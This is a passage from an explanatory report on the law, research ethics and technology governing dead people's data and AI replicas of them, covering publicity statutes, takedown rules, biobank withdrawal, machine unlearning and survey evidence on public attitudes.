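For decades, California's right covered mainly merchandise and advertising. It exempted films, books and songs unless they amounted to advertising for something else. The California Senate Judiciary Committee calls this the "expressive works" exemption. Digital replicas made the exemption more valuable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the example of James Dean, whose computer-generated likeness filmmakers cast in a new film in 2019, 64 years after his death.

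AB 1836 imposes liability for producing, distributing or making available a replica of a dead personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without the heirs' prior consent. A later subdivision still limits liability to uses connected with products, services and advertising. Read literally, that limit would cancel most of the new protection. A defendant could argue for the literal reading, but a court would probably treat the limit as a leftover, since the legislature plainly meant to cover films and songs.

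New York now requires heirs' consent for similar uses and for live musical performances, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. That would cover a concert featuring a projected image of a dead singer.

California law and the federal bill both define a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. This excludes obvious cartoons and text. Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his dead fiancée, which wrote messages in her style, would not have been a digital replica even if he had opened it to the public. A company could also offer text conversations with a dead author without creating a digital replica, although using her name to sell them might break other publicity rules.

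The federal bill covers making an unauthorized replica available to the public. It also covers offering the public a product or service that exists mainly to replicate a specifically identified person without permission, or marketing one for that purpose. Helen's son could therefore keep a speaking replica of her on his phone. If he posted a video of it, whoever had inherited the right could act against him. His sister could do so only if she had inherited a share of that right, no matter how many of the underlying messages she had written.

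It is less clear how the bill would apply to a replica service that lets customers upload a dead relative's data. Such a service is designed to copy particular people, but its maker has not identified them in advance. The company would argue that it sells a general tool and its customers choose the subjects. Heirs would reply that the company still produces each replica and is liable if it makes one available to the public knowing that nobody authorized it.

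The Danish proposal sets a simpler limit. It would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice with the public without consent, but making one for private use would remain lawful.

### Training falls outside all of them

None of these laws regulates training itself. A developer could train a music model on every recording a dead singer made without infringing the rights that AB 1836 or the NO FAKES bill gives her heirs, though copyright owners might object. Her heirs would have a claim only if someone used the model to produce or publish a recognizable imitation of her. Helen's hospital and chatbot company could likewise train general models on her records and conversations, since neither use publishes her voice or face.

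Of the laws on digital replicas, those that cover tools come closest to regulating training. Tennessee's act makes it unlawful to distribute software whose main purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorization. The federal bill has a similar rule for products. If someone fine-tuned a voice model on a dead singer's interviews and posted it online as a copy of her, heirs in Tennessee could take legal action against him for offering the model, even before anyone had used it to make a song. But he could train the same model and keep it to himself without violating the act, because the violation is distributing it.

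Makers of general tools face much less risk of liability, because the bill protects the maker of a product that can produce replicas unless the product meets the test for copying identified people. This matters because current voice-cloning systems do not need training on the person they copy. The Qwen system that copies a voice from three seconds of audio is a general tool, so its makers would probably owe a dead person's heirs nothing. The user who supplied the audio and published the result would be liable, but may be anonymous and have no money.

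### Exceptions and remedies

The American laws have broadly similar exceptions, which allow fleeting uses and replicas in news coverage, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and historical or biographical works can also use replicas, even if the works are partly fictional, unless the replica gives the false impression of an authentic recording. In California, this exception is lost only if the maker also intended that impression.

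The documentary *Roadrunner* (2021), about the chef Anthony Bourdain, shows where that line might fall. Its director used an AI copy of Bourdain's voice to speak lines Bourdain had written but never recorded, without telling viewers in the film. Under the federal bill this would probably need the heirs' permission, because audiences took the voice for a recording. A notice on screen might have brought the film within the exception. Outside that exception, a notice that a replica is unauthorized or made with AI is no defense for publishing it without permission.

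In California, heirs can recover the greater of $10,000 or their actual losses. Under the federal bill, an individual would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online platform at least $25,000. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Heirs could also obtain a court order to stop the use, and winning plaintiffs would recover reasonable legal fees. Recovering fees may matter most to an ordinary family, since few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $5,000.

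Most families would never sue and would depend on the takedown procedure. The owner of the right would send the platform a signed notice identifying the replica, and the platform would have to remove it as soon as practicable. Some platforms would also have to block exact copies that users uploaded later. This would not block a slightly different fake, so the family would have to find it and send another notice.

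### Dolly Parton

The singer Dolly Parton died in Nashville on 25 August 2026, aged 80. On 4 September her sister Stella complained on Instagram about a flood of AI-generated posts, according to Euronews' *Dolly Parton’s sister criticises 'AI and endless garbage'* (2026) and Patton's *Dolly Parton's Sister Says 'Fake AI Garbage' Has Been Challenging to Ignore* (2026). An independent blog post, SmarterArticles' *Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026), cites the news site Mashable for some of the details. Within two days of the death, YouTube was promoting videos whose preview images showed Parton in a hospital gown with tubes taped to her face. Most of the videos carried YouTube's label for AI-altered material.

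Parton had almost as much legal protection as anyone could. She was famous, her likeness was extremely valuable, and she died in the state that had passed the ELVIS Act two years earlier. Her estate could presumably have argued that the images used her likeness without authorization. But each image might have come from a different uploader, possibly abroad, and a lawsuit would take far longer than the few days in which such a video earns money. The federal bill's takedown procedure would suit this problem better, and the label on the videos would not have excused them.

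Stella Parton's complaint was also about grief, but the law gives a sister no claim on that ground. Only the owner of the right could act, and if that owner licensed AI tributes, the family could not stop it. Chinese law fits her complaint better because it gives the claim to relatives, but even there a sister could sue only if no spouse, child or parent was alive.

### Sora and the King estate

Companies often decide what users can make before any court rules on it. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for generating and sharing short videos, on 30 September 2025. Living people could choose whether others could put them in videos, but users did not need anyone's permission to depict historical figures. Some made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop.

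On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused depictions of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Representatives of other figures could also ask OpenAI not to depict those figures.

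The restriction took 16 days, much less than a lawsuit would have, and it applied before a video was generated, which is earlier than any replica statute does. But OpenAI required permission only for depicting the living, so users could depict a dead person until somebody with authority noticed and complained. King's estate was unusually able to do that because it had lawyers, a well-known spokeswoman and a Georgia precedent in its own name. Nobody was likely to complain on behalf of a figure whose family had died out, and the policy hardly addressed people who had never been public figures.

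Such a policy also applies only to the company's own products, and the company can change it without consulting anyone. Historians and teachers who wanted to depict King for a serious purpose could not contest the pause in court.

### The free expression objection

Film-makers and civil liberties groups object that heirs could use these rights to control how others portray history. California's 70-year term would run until 2038 for Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, and until 2050 for John Lennon. An estate that sells licences has reason to favour flattering portrayals. Copyright has already caused a similar problem. The makers of *Selma* (2014) had to write new speeches for King because another studio held the film rights to his own.

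The constitutional objection to such laws predates AI. In 1979, when a nephew of the silent-film star Rudolph Valentino sued over a fictional television film about him, Chief Justice Rose Bird of California's Supreme Court wrote separately that the constitution protected such films, whether or not publicity rights outlived the person. The US Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity only once, in 1977, when it let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act. That ruling gives little guidance on realistic imitations of the dead.

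Supporters reply that the replica laws do not restrict most portrayals. An actor can still play King, a novelist can invent his thoughts, and a documentary can use genuine footage. Only a realistic computer-generated copy needs permission, and the exceptions cover much of what historians and satirists do. The federal bill also exempts nonprofit libraries and archives, and universities when they have no commercial aim. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists these exemptions among the changes in the latest version. The supporters' reply works well for a feature film with lawyers who can assess the exceptions before release.

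This answer is weaker for someone who posts a satirical clip. In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" without addressing the real privacy harms. The takedown procedure supports part of her case. Heirs could complain with an electronic signature, but the person who posted the clip would have to answer with a physical signature witnessed by a notary, give an address and accept the authority of a federal court. Even then, the platform would not have to restore the clip, and it could not do so for at least 14 days without losing its protection from liability, a delay that would leave satire about current news out of date.

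To deter false notices, the bill would make anyone who knowingly sends one liable for at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing falsehood. But platforms would risk damages by leaving a disputed clip online and very little by removing it, so most would probably remove it without checking whether it was satire. Donaldson reports that some senators who let the bill through committee were still worried about legitimate speech.

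The sponsors' main argument also applies less well to the dead. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against scammers and online predators who exploit people's voices and faces. Scammers can still use a dead man's cloned voice to defraud his widow, and a fake sexual video of a dead woman can devastate her children. But legislators could ban both without giving an estate the power to license or refuse every realistic depiction of a singer for 70 years.

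## Withdrawing data and shutting down replicas

A takedown notice can remove a video of a dead singer from a platform, but it does not shut down the replica that produced the video or any model trained on her recordings. Stopping their use requires other procedures. Biobanks have the most developed withdrawal procedures, although they designed them for living participants.

### UK Biobank's three routes

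Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, trace the right to withdraw to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The code let a person end an experiment that had become physically or mentally unbearable. Later codes widened this into a right to leave at any time. A biobank participant has no experiment to leave, so withdrawing mostly means forbidding future use of what the biobank already holds.

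UK Biobank lets participants choose how much to forbid, without giving a reason.

| Route | Letters and calls | New health records | Data and samples already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stop | UK Biobank keeps collecting them | Researchers can still use them |
| No further access | Stop | Stop | Researchers can still use them |
| No further use | Stop | Stop | UK Biobank destroys them |

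According to Melham and colleagues, UK Biobank warned participants that even if they chose "no further use", it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out, would keep some information for audit, and could not remove their data from a finished analysis. This was still a more complete withdrawal than at HUNT, a Norwegian biobank that let ongoing projects keep a withdrawn participant's de-identified data.

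Few people withdraw, even after bad publicity. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee counted 31 withdrawals after press coverage of insurers' access, 166 after coverage of access by researchers in China, and 158 in the month after news of the 2026 sale listings. Most of the 158 chose the "no further use" option.

### Removal from the research platform

For years, UK Biobank's contract told researchers to handle withdrawals "promptly and appropriately" and left them to decide what that meant. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* announced a stricter system from 1 April 2026. DNAnexus, the American company that runs the research platform, would begin removing data from projects that had not acted. DNAnexus' *Updating Projects for Participant Withdrawal* sets out the process:

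1. The platform notifies the project's administrators that a participant has withdrawn.
2. The project has 90 days to update its data. During that time, its researchers can go on using the withdrawn person's records.
3. If nobody acts, the platform removes the supplied files and databases that contain those records. Any analysis running on them fails.
4. When an administrator completes the update, the platform supplies new versions without the person.

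Enforcement began only three weeks before UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April, and it is unclear whether any project went through a forced removal in that time. In October, UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and health-data bodies to approve reopening, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

The automatic step covers only files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers also make their own files by extracting, cleaning and combining records. In *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, a thread on UK Biobank's forum, a researcher asked whether to write new code to filter these files or rebuild them all. A UK Biobank analyst replied that the 90-day limit applied to these files too, but the researcher still has to filter or rebuild them.

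Another researcher, David Hinds, pointed out that the limit does not cover how often notices arrive. He had received four, in May and September 2023, December 2024 and August 2025. The data of a participant who left in November 2023, after *The Observer*'s story about insurers, could have stayed in his files for another year before he heard of the withdrawal.

### Copies, results and weights

Forced removal does not affect data outside the platform. UK Biobank's committee reported that about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024, and that about 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that only those who had met their deletion duties would regain access to the platform. Losing access matters much more to a team in the middle of a project than to one that has moved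 on to other work. The committee also recommended audits, because a confirmation does not prove that the data was deleted.

Finished analyses also stay as they are after data is withdrawn. This has little effect on privacy when they report averages over thousands of people, but it may matter to someone who objected to the research itself.

Trained models are harder to classify. The platform's withdrawal instructions cover files and databases but do not mention weights. The committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. If that is right, a file of weights is partly a copy of the records, and a participant who chose "no further use" could reasonably expect UK Biobank to deal with it. UK Biobank's AI rules leave the researcher to judge whether a model exposes records. The committee called for an urgent review.

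### Relatives of dead participants

Relatives cannot withdraw a dead participant from UK Biobank, which offers its three withdrawal routes only to the participant. A relative can telephone to report a death, and UK Biobank lists such calls among the reasons for recording someone as lost to follow-up, but the call does not remove any data.

Relatives also cannot choose the milder withdrawal options. If Helen Marsh had been a UK Biobank participant, her daughter could not use "no further access" to stop UK Biobank from adding the GP records it gained permission to collect in 2026, after Helen's death.

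As of 22 May 2026, UK Biobank was waiting for decisions from 109 people it had replied to after they asked about withdrawing. If one of them died before answering, the unfinished request would be good evidence of what the person wanted, but nobody could complete it under UK Biobank's published withdrawal routes.

### Why deleting a record leaves a model unchanged

Some calculations are easy to correct after a deletion without going back to the remaining data. If 100 people have an average height of 170 cm and one who is 190 cm tall withdraws, the new average is (100 × 170 − 190) ÷ 99, or about 169.8 cm.

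Training a neural network does not allow this kind of subtraction. In its simplest form, each step follows this rule:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error on the current record would change if each weight rose slightly, and it depends on the old weights. If Helen's record came fifth, it changed the weights that the program used to calculate the sixth adjustment, which changed the seventh, and so on through millions of steps. A developer who saved her adjustment and subtracted it at the end would not remove its effects on the later adjustments. Deleting her file from the hospital's server would not change the weights at all, because they are stored separately.

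This gives a strict standard for machine unlearning. The starting weights and the order of the records are usually random, so training on the same data can produce many slightly different models. A method exactly unlearns Helen's record if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without her record would.

### Retraining and sharding

Retraining from scratch without the record meets the standard by definition. This is practical for a small model, such as the disease model that Shmatko and colleagues trained on UK Biobank data, which has only about two million weights. Fully retraining a large chatbot for each request would be far too expensive.

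Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed an exact method that takes less computation than retraining everything. The developer divides the records at random into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each. To make a prediction, software combines all the models' answers, for example by a vote. A record affects only the model trained on its shard, so deleting it requires retraining only that model.

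If 500,000 records are split into 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on 25,000 records, or 5% of the original work. The saving shrinks when several people withdraw, because their records will rarely all be in the same shard. Any one deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so *k* deletions all miss it with probability 0.95^*k*, and the average number of shards affected is 20 × (1 − 0.95^*k*).

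| Deletions handled together | Shards affected, on average | Share of training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 158 | 20.0 | 100% |

The last row uses the 158 withdrawals that UK Biobank confirmed after the sale listings. A developer who handled them together would have saved no computation by sharding. Handling them one at a time would have taken 158 shard retrainings, equal to almost eight full ones.

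Sharding also leaves each model with less data. If 200 participants have a rare disease, each model trains on about ten of them, which may be too few to learn from. The developer must also choose this design before training and keep a record of which shard holds each person's data.

For a biobank model of modest size, fully retraining every three months is probably the better policy. It would fit the platform's 90-day limit and take the same amount of computing whether three people or three thousand withdrew. That matters if relatives gain the right to withdraw dead participants' data. If the families of 1% of UK Biobank's 57,000 dead participants used that right, their 570 requests would affect every shard.

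Neither method recalls copies. If a developer has already released the weights, a retrained version replaces only the copies that users choose to update.

### How far anyone can verify approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning alters the finished model and skips most of the retraining. A common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted record, so that the model is less likely to generate it, while training normally on other data to preserve the model's general ability. This takes little compute, but it is difficult to show that it worked.

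Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a language model's other abilities. On average, the models still held 21% of the knowledge the methods were supposed to remove. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model small enough for an ordinary computer, the figure rose to 83%, which a test of the full-size model would have missed. The methods had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

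Average results can also hide failures on individual records. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Security* that the usual tests, which attack every record in the same way, overstate how well unlearning protects records. Attacks designed for each record found more traces. Some unlearning methods left certain records less exposed but others more exposed, including records nobody had asked to remove, so one family's request could make another patient's data easier to detect.

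Unlearning is also hard to verify in medical models. The trace that Stibbe and colleagues detected in their hospital model was barely above chance, even averaged over many patients. An auditor looking only for Helen's data in such a model would probably find nothing before the unlearning, so finding nothing afterwards would prove little.

A mathematical guarantee avoids some of these problems. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) continue training on the remaining data while adding random noise. They prove a limit on how much the result can differ statistically from a model trained without the deleted record. The noise tends to reduce accuracy. The guarantee also depends on the developer following the procedure, so an outsider with only the weights cannot confirm it. A family or regulator would need the developer's training records, as they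 would to confirm an ordinary retraining.

### Legacy requests to chatbot companies

Deleting a dead relative's chatbot history is technically simpler, but the procedure for requesting it is less developed. In 2025, van Kempen and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of popular chatbots and found that OpenAI typically removed deleted chats within 30 days, while Anthropic kept them for up to 30 days unless the law required longer. Character.AI could keep some data for legal or safety reasons, with no clear end date. These policies are designed for living users who delete their own chats, and companies revise them often.

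Their test of ChatGPT and Replika was small. Three people each opened one account on each service, entered the invented details, including a card number, and waited a day. They then asked six questions, three as the account holder and three as a friend of the dead user. As the account holder, they asked, for example, whether the chatbot would delete the chats after her death and whether her children could have the account. As the friend, they asked for deletion and personal details, and asked the chatbot to impersonate her.

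Both chatbots referred formal requests to the company. Replika granted the friend's other two requests. ChatGPT refused them but indicated that whoever was using the account could have the history deleted without proof of death. Helen's son could therefore erase her conversations before his sister knew they existed. Replika reported no automatic deletion after a user's death and no reliable way to verify that a user had died.

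These answers are weak evidence about what the companies do. A chatbot can describe its maker's procedures wrongly, and the researchers did not send either company a formal request or check whether any data was deleted. The "friend" was already logged in and could presumably have scrolled through many of the same details, so Replika's disclosure is less alarming than it seems. The impersonation matters more, because nobody had checked whether the dead user wanted it.

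van Kempen and colleagues propose that companies let users choose deletion at death or after a set period of inactivity, and that deletion should include removing the data's influence on models. For a large general model, no company can yet prove that it has done the last part.

### Haneman's right of deletion

Victoria Haneman's *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) proposes giving survivors a legal right over a dead person's data. According to Peacock's summary in *When the Dead Text Back*, a fiduciary such as an executor could have the data deleted within twelve months. The proposal would regulate access to the data, not the replicas made from it. Haneman is concerned with private replicas of ordinary people, whom publicity law seldom protects.

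Peacock argues that American law on dead people's accounts gives companies too much power. Most Americans die without a will, so the terms of service often govern what happens to their accounts. Those terms usually favour the company, and few people read them. This most disadvantages groups that are less likely to have a will, including people on lower incomes and Black Americans. Peacock adds that the law does not require platforms to offer permanent deletion.

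Under Haneman's rule, Helen's husband could make the chatbot company delete her conversations, which would keep them out of later training and out of his stepson's replica of her. He could not remove messages from his stepson's phone. A right to delete stored data would also leave models already trained on it unchanged, unless the statute covered those models too.

The time limit protects historians and companies from endless claims, but it expires before many families will have learned that a company trained on the data. A bigger weakness is that only a fiduciary can use the right. When someone dies without a will, a relative often has to apply to a court for that authority, and many families with little property to divide never do. Unless the next of kin could use the right directly, it would be least useful to the people Haneman most wants to help.

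Deletion can also destroy something other relatives treasure. Helen's husband could erase the only copy of her last conversations to stop a replica, so a good law would require the company to offer the family an export first.

### Ending a replica

A replica is easier to erase than one record in a general model, because the builder can discard everything made from the person's data and leave the underlying model alone. How the builder does this depends on how the replica works.

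| Part | What to delete | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The description and samples of the person's words | Any copy of them |
| Retrieval archive | The stored passages and their index | The original messages |
| Fine-tuned model | The adapted weights and their backups | A downloaded copy, or training again on the archive |
| Cloned voice | The saved voice profile and the sample recording | A few seconds of any other recording |

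These deletions are complete only if the service used the data for nothing else. According to van Kempen and colleagues, Replika trains its models on users' messages. If a service did the same with an uploaded archive, the company would still have the ordinary unlearning problem of removing the archive's influence from its trained models after deleting the replica.

A sensible first step is to suspend access to the replica, which stops the harm and can be reversed. The company can then return the source material, such as interviews, voicemails, photographs and letters, and delete the rest. It should ask separately about mourners' conversations with the replica, because these record the mourners' grief as well as an imitation of the dead person's voice. The shutdown may not last, because anyone who keeps the returned material can build another replica.

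Shutting down a replica quickly can also hurt people. Morris and Brubaker warn of a "second death", in which a mourner loses the replica after losing the person. Helen's daughter may want the replica gone today while a grandchild still talks to it every evening. Suspending the replica for a few months, with notice to everyone who uses it, would give the family time to discuss the decision before anyone destroys anything.

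The account holder has the clearest power to order a shutdown, so the people a replica was made for may be unable to end it. The hypothetical father who secretly made a replica for his children had paid for a twenty-year subscription, and the children could not end it without breaking his contract. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who devised the case, recommend that companies plan how to retire replicas with dignity, and suggest that some families might want a kind of digital funeral.

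Other people have partial powers. Heirs who own a publicity right can act against a published replica. Michael Bommer's family agreed in advance that his wife could decide on deletion. This is the simplest arrangement and needs no new law. Someone who doesn't hold the account can usually only submit a complaint form, and some of the products that Shi and DiFranzo audited had no visible complaint form.

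In Europe, a living correspondent may have a stronger claim than any of the heirs. The GDPR protects the messages that Helen's daughter wrote, but not Helen's. Her brother's private use of the archive is probably exempt, but the company that processes it for him is not. She could ask the company to erase her messages, and it would have to rebuild a fine-tuned replica without them. The replica would still exist, but it would lose much of what made its conversations sound like her family's.

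A replica can also end because its provider closes, is sold or loses access to the model the replica depends on. Closure stops the conversations but doesn't determine what happens to the files, which may be among the company's few assets. After 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, only living customers could delete their genetic data before the company sold its database. A replica contract can prevent a dead person's data from being sold this way by requiring the company to return and delete all of it if the company closes or changes hands.

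None of these powers is much use against a replica that runs on a private computer. If Helen's son builds his with freely available models, there is no provider to complain to and no subscription to cancel. His sister would have to persuade him to delete it, or find a court willing to order him to.

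## What people want done with their data and likeness

Few people record whether researchers may keep using their health data after they die, or whether a relative may build a replica of them. Hospitals, companies and families then have to guess, though surveys give them some guidance. Most respondents accept medical research on their data after death, but far fewer want a replica of themselves.

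### Health research after death

The 2019 review by Bak and colleagues covered 16 studies and about 5,400 people, and reported that acceptance of research after death was high. But only four of the studies, with 407 people, dealt with research use. Of those people, 383 were parents of seriously ill or dead children and 24 managed biobanks. Two-thirds of the 5,400 came from a single American survey about whether to tell relatives a dead participant's genetic results. None of the 16 studies asked research participants about research on their own data after death.

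*Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data* (Kucharska, Ali and Moriarty, 2026) added seven newer studies with 2,151 people. More than half of them were the American biobank donors whose views on relatives' access changed after enrolment, but two of the other studies asked patients directly about sharing health data after death.

| Who answered | Answers about use after death |
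|---|---|
| 362 Canadian parents of children with cancer or rare diseases | 46.5% would allow whatever research was necessary, 21% only the original purpose, and 3.5% no new research; 49% said researchers should contact the parents |
| 12 Australian parents whose children had died of cancer | All agreed to current and future research |
| 24 Polish biobank managers | 83% supported use unless the person had objected in writing |
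| 206 patients at an American emergency department | About 75% would share their electronic health records, and nearly 80% their genetic data |
| 204 COVID-19 patients in Iran | 42% would share all their health data, 30% some and 17% none; most of the rest were unsure |

The Canadian percentages add up to 120, so some parents gave more than one answer. A parent could, for example, welcome further research but want a phone call first. Bak and colleagues count 96.5% of these parents as accepting research after a child's death, but that figure includes the 21% who would limit research to the original purpose. That limit would probably rule out training a general medical model on data from tissue collected to study one cancer.

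The American patients were much more willing to share their data after death than during life. About 45% would share their health records now and 75% would after death, while for genetic data the figure roughly doubled from 40%. Nobody has studied why, but one possible reason is that insurers and employers can't use the information against someone who has died. Only 35% of the people approached took part, so the 75% represent about a quarter of everyone approached. If those who declined were warier of sharing data, the true share could be much lower, and might not be a majority.

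The Iranian survey also compared kinds of data, but those results are hard to use. Only 8% said they would share medication records after death, although 42% would share everything. This may be because each person named just one kind of data. The overall split, with nearly three-quarters willing to share something, is more believable and resembles the American result.

Neither review reports any answers about training AI models, and the closest evidence is about who would use the data and why. In a Canadian study of 48 older people with HIV, 81% of those surveyed would join a biobank, but some hesitated over research with unclear aims or a profit motive. Dutch patients trusted medical researchers but worried that companies would raise insurance premiums or help employers discriminate. These people would probably accept a hospital model that predicts heart disease, but their answers do not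 support letting a company use the same records for a commercial chatbot.

### Patients and their next of kin

In Jordan, about 80% of 476 members of the public agreed that consent forms should offer options for what happens to samples after the donor's death, and 88% wanted donors to be able to say how long a biobank could store them. These answers show that people want to be asked, but they don't show what people would choose. The best evidence on that is still the CHRIS study, where most participants left their samples and data available.

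Bak, Veeken and colleagues (2021), in *Health data research on sudden cardiac arrest*, interviewed 12 Dutch survivors and seven of their partners and relatives. All the survivors had given data to a cardiac arrest registry and believed that their consent would continue after death. Some had only assumed this, because nobody had discussed it with them. The next of kin were more hesitant. One survivor's sister disliked the idea of researchers using genetic data after someone had died. Another's partner first thought it might be good to delete the data once they had served their purpose, but then decided that the data were more useful to science than to the patient.

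Some survivors doubted that their relatives would choose as they would. Others trusted their relatives, and one man named his brother as the right person to decide. The brother agreed, but said researchers should wait a few months before asking, because a newly bereaved family might give "an emotional instead of a rational answer". One patient's wife wanted researchers to ask at once, because she would not want to learn later that they already had the data.

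The interviewers also described someone who dies before anyone can ask for consent, as usually happens after a cardiac arrest. Most interviewees thought researchers could use that person's data without even notifying the family. One survivor called this cheating, arguing that researchers ask the living for permission to use their DNA and should treat the dead the same way.

The contrast between patients and relatives is only suggestive because there were just seven next of kin, and the survivors had already agreed to research. Kucharska and colleagues offer a plausible reason why these relatives were more cautious than those in the 2019 review, most of whom were parents who had made the original decision for their child. A wife or sister who played no part in the decision may not know the person's reasons, and may refuse as a precaution.

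### When the dead person said no

In the large American survey in the 2019 review, 3,630 people considered the case of Pat, a fictional cancer patient who had died after giving DNA for research. The respondents were patients in a pancreatic cancer biobank, their spouses and blood relatives, and healthy volunteers. They were 98% white, with an average age of 66. About 90% thought researchers should offer Pat's genetic results to a spouse, and 70–75% said the same of adult children. When told that Pat had not wanted to share the results, only a third said this wish should be honoured.

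Few respondents would have made Pat's choice. Only 4.4% of the patients and relatives and 6.5% of the healthy volunteers wanted their own results to stay private after death. People may find it easier to set aside a wish they don't share. Members of research ethics boards were far more willing to honour a refusal. In a separate survey of 65 American members, 88% were willing to do so.

These answers do not show that people would override the dead's wishes on other matters. A genetic result may protect a daughter's health, but she gains nothing comparable if a company trains a model on her mother's records or her brother builds a replica of their mother.

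### An experiment on replicas

In August 2023, a study funded by Seoul National University tested how much a dead person's wishes affect people's views of replicas of that person. Its participants, 222 American adults from online survey panels, read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures, but don't know what she would have wanted.

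Participants first rated how acceptable this was to society on a five-point scale. They rated it again after learning that Catherine's parents had agreed. Finally, about half of them, chosen at random, read that Catherine had agreed to a replica while alive, and the others read that she had refused.

| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wishes were unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
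| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| She had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| She had refused | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Approval was about twenty times as high when Catherine had agreed as when she had refused. Participants treated her silence much more like a refusal than like consent. Her parents' agreement raised approval by 16 percentage points, about a third as much as her own did. A quarter of those who read that she had agreed still found the replica unacceptable.

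The experiment had no comparison group that rated the replica a second time without learning anything new, so it measures the gap between consent and refusal better than the effect of either one. The researcher also excluded the roughly one in three people who failed comprehension questions. A "virtual android" may sound more alarming than a chatbot that writes in someone's style, and a story about an old man who recorded interviews for his grandchildren might have produced quite different answers.

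### For oneself and for a relative

Of the same participants, 28% said they would have agreed to the replica if they had been in Catherine's place and could have recorded a preference before the accident, and 59% said they would not. If they had been her parents, only 17% would have let her friends go ahead, and 66% would have refused.

People therefore seem more cautious on behalf of a relative than for themselves, as the Dutch relatives were about health data. Some of this caution may come from uncertainty, because participants knew their own wishes when they answered as Catherine but had to decide without knowing her wishes when they answered as her parents. Similarly, British families agree to organ donation far more often when they know what the patient wanted.

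Wanting to be replicated is also different from wanting to use a replica. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age.'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to a griefbot after losing their partner. Japanese surveys between 2021 and 2023 found that 1.3% to 6.6% of people were willing to interact with an AI recreation of someone who had died. In a Japanese online survey of 1,000 people in February 2025, 30–40% were receptive to AI images and videos of historical figures, people from the early twentieth century and their own ancestors, though fewer were receptive to chatting with them. This may reflect growing acceptance, but a recreation of an ancestor whom nobody alive remembers is also easier to accept than one of a spouse who died recently.

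Feeling close to a dead person does not predict whether someone will accept an AI recreation of them. A Japanese analysis of newspaper letters and online posts about an AI recreation of the singer Hibari Misora found that some people welcomed the reunion because they felt close to her, while others rejected it for the same reason. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar split among Character.AI users. One compared talking to a bot of a dead person with talking at a grave, while another was disgusted by a bot of a dead child.

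### What mourners did

People who have talked to a replica are more positive. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) invited 16 bereaved people, aged 22 to 50, to chat with two AI versions of someone they had lost. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them, like a family archivist. Participants wrote a short description of the person beforehand. GPT-4 produced the replies, and a researcher checked them before passing them on. Each chat lasted about 20 minutes.

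Most participants preferred the version that spoke as the dead person. Several also addressed the archivist as "grandma" or "grandpa". One woman preferred the archivist because it "felt less like impersonating". According to TechNews' *AI 故人體驗趨近成熟，但受試者擔心仍有依賴上癮風險* (2026), nearly all participants would use the system again.

The mourners cared more about whether the replica sounded right than whether its facts were correct. For one man, a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used ruined the conversation. A mourner's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a replica represents the dead person truthfully.

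The study recruited only people willing to try such a system, and only two of the 16 had lost the person within the past year, so it shows little about what people choose in the first weeks of grief. Participants saw a danger in using the system at that stage, though mostly for others. One found her conversation deeply meaningful but feared that her brother, who was still struggling with the death, could become addicted to looking for an answer.

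For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a replica for at least a month, so the study leaves out anyone who tried one and soon stopped. Seventeen of them had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so rules that applied only to specialist replica companies would have missed most of these replicas. Some users protected the dead person's privacy without any rule requiring it. One woman gave the chatbot her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses but withheld what she considered family shame. Users also corrected replies that did not sound like the person, and over time the replicas tended to become kinder than the people they imitated.

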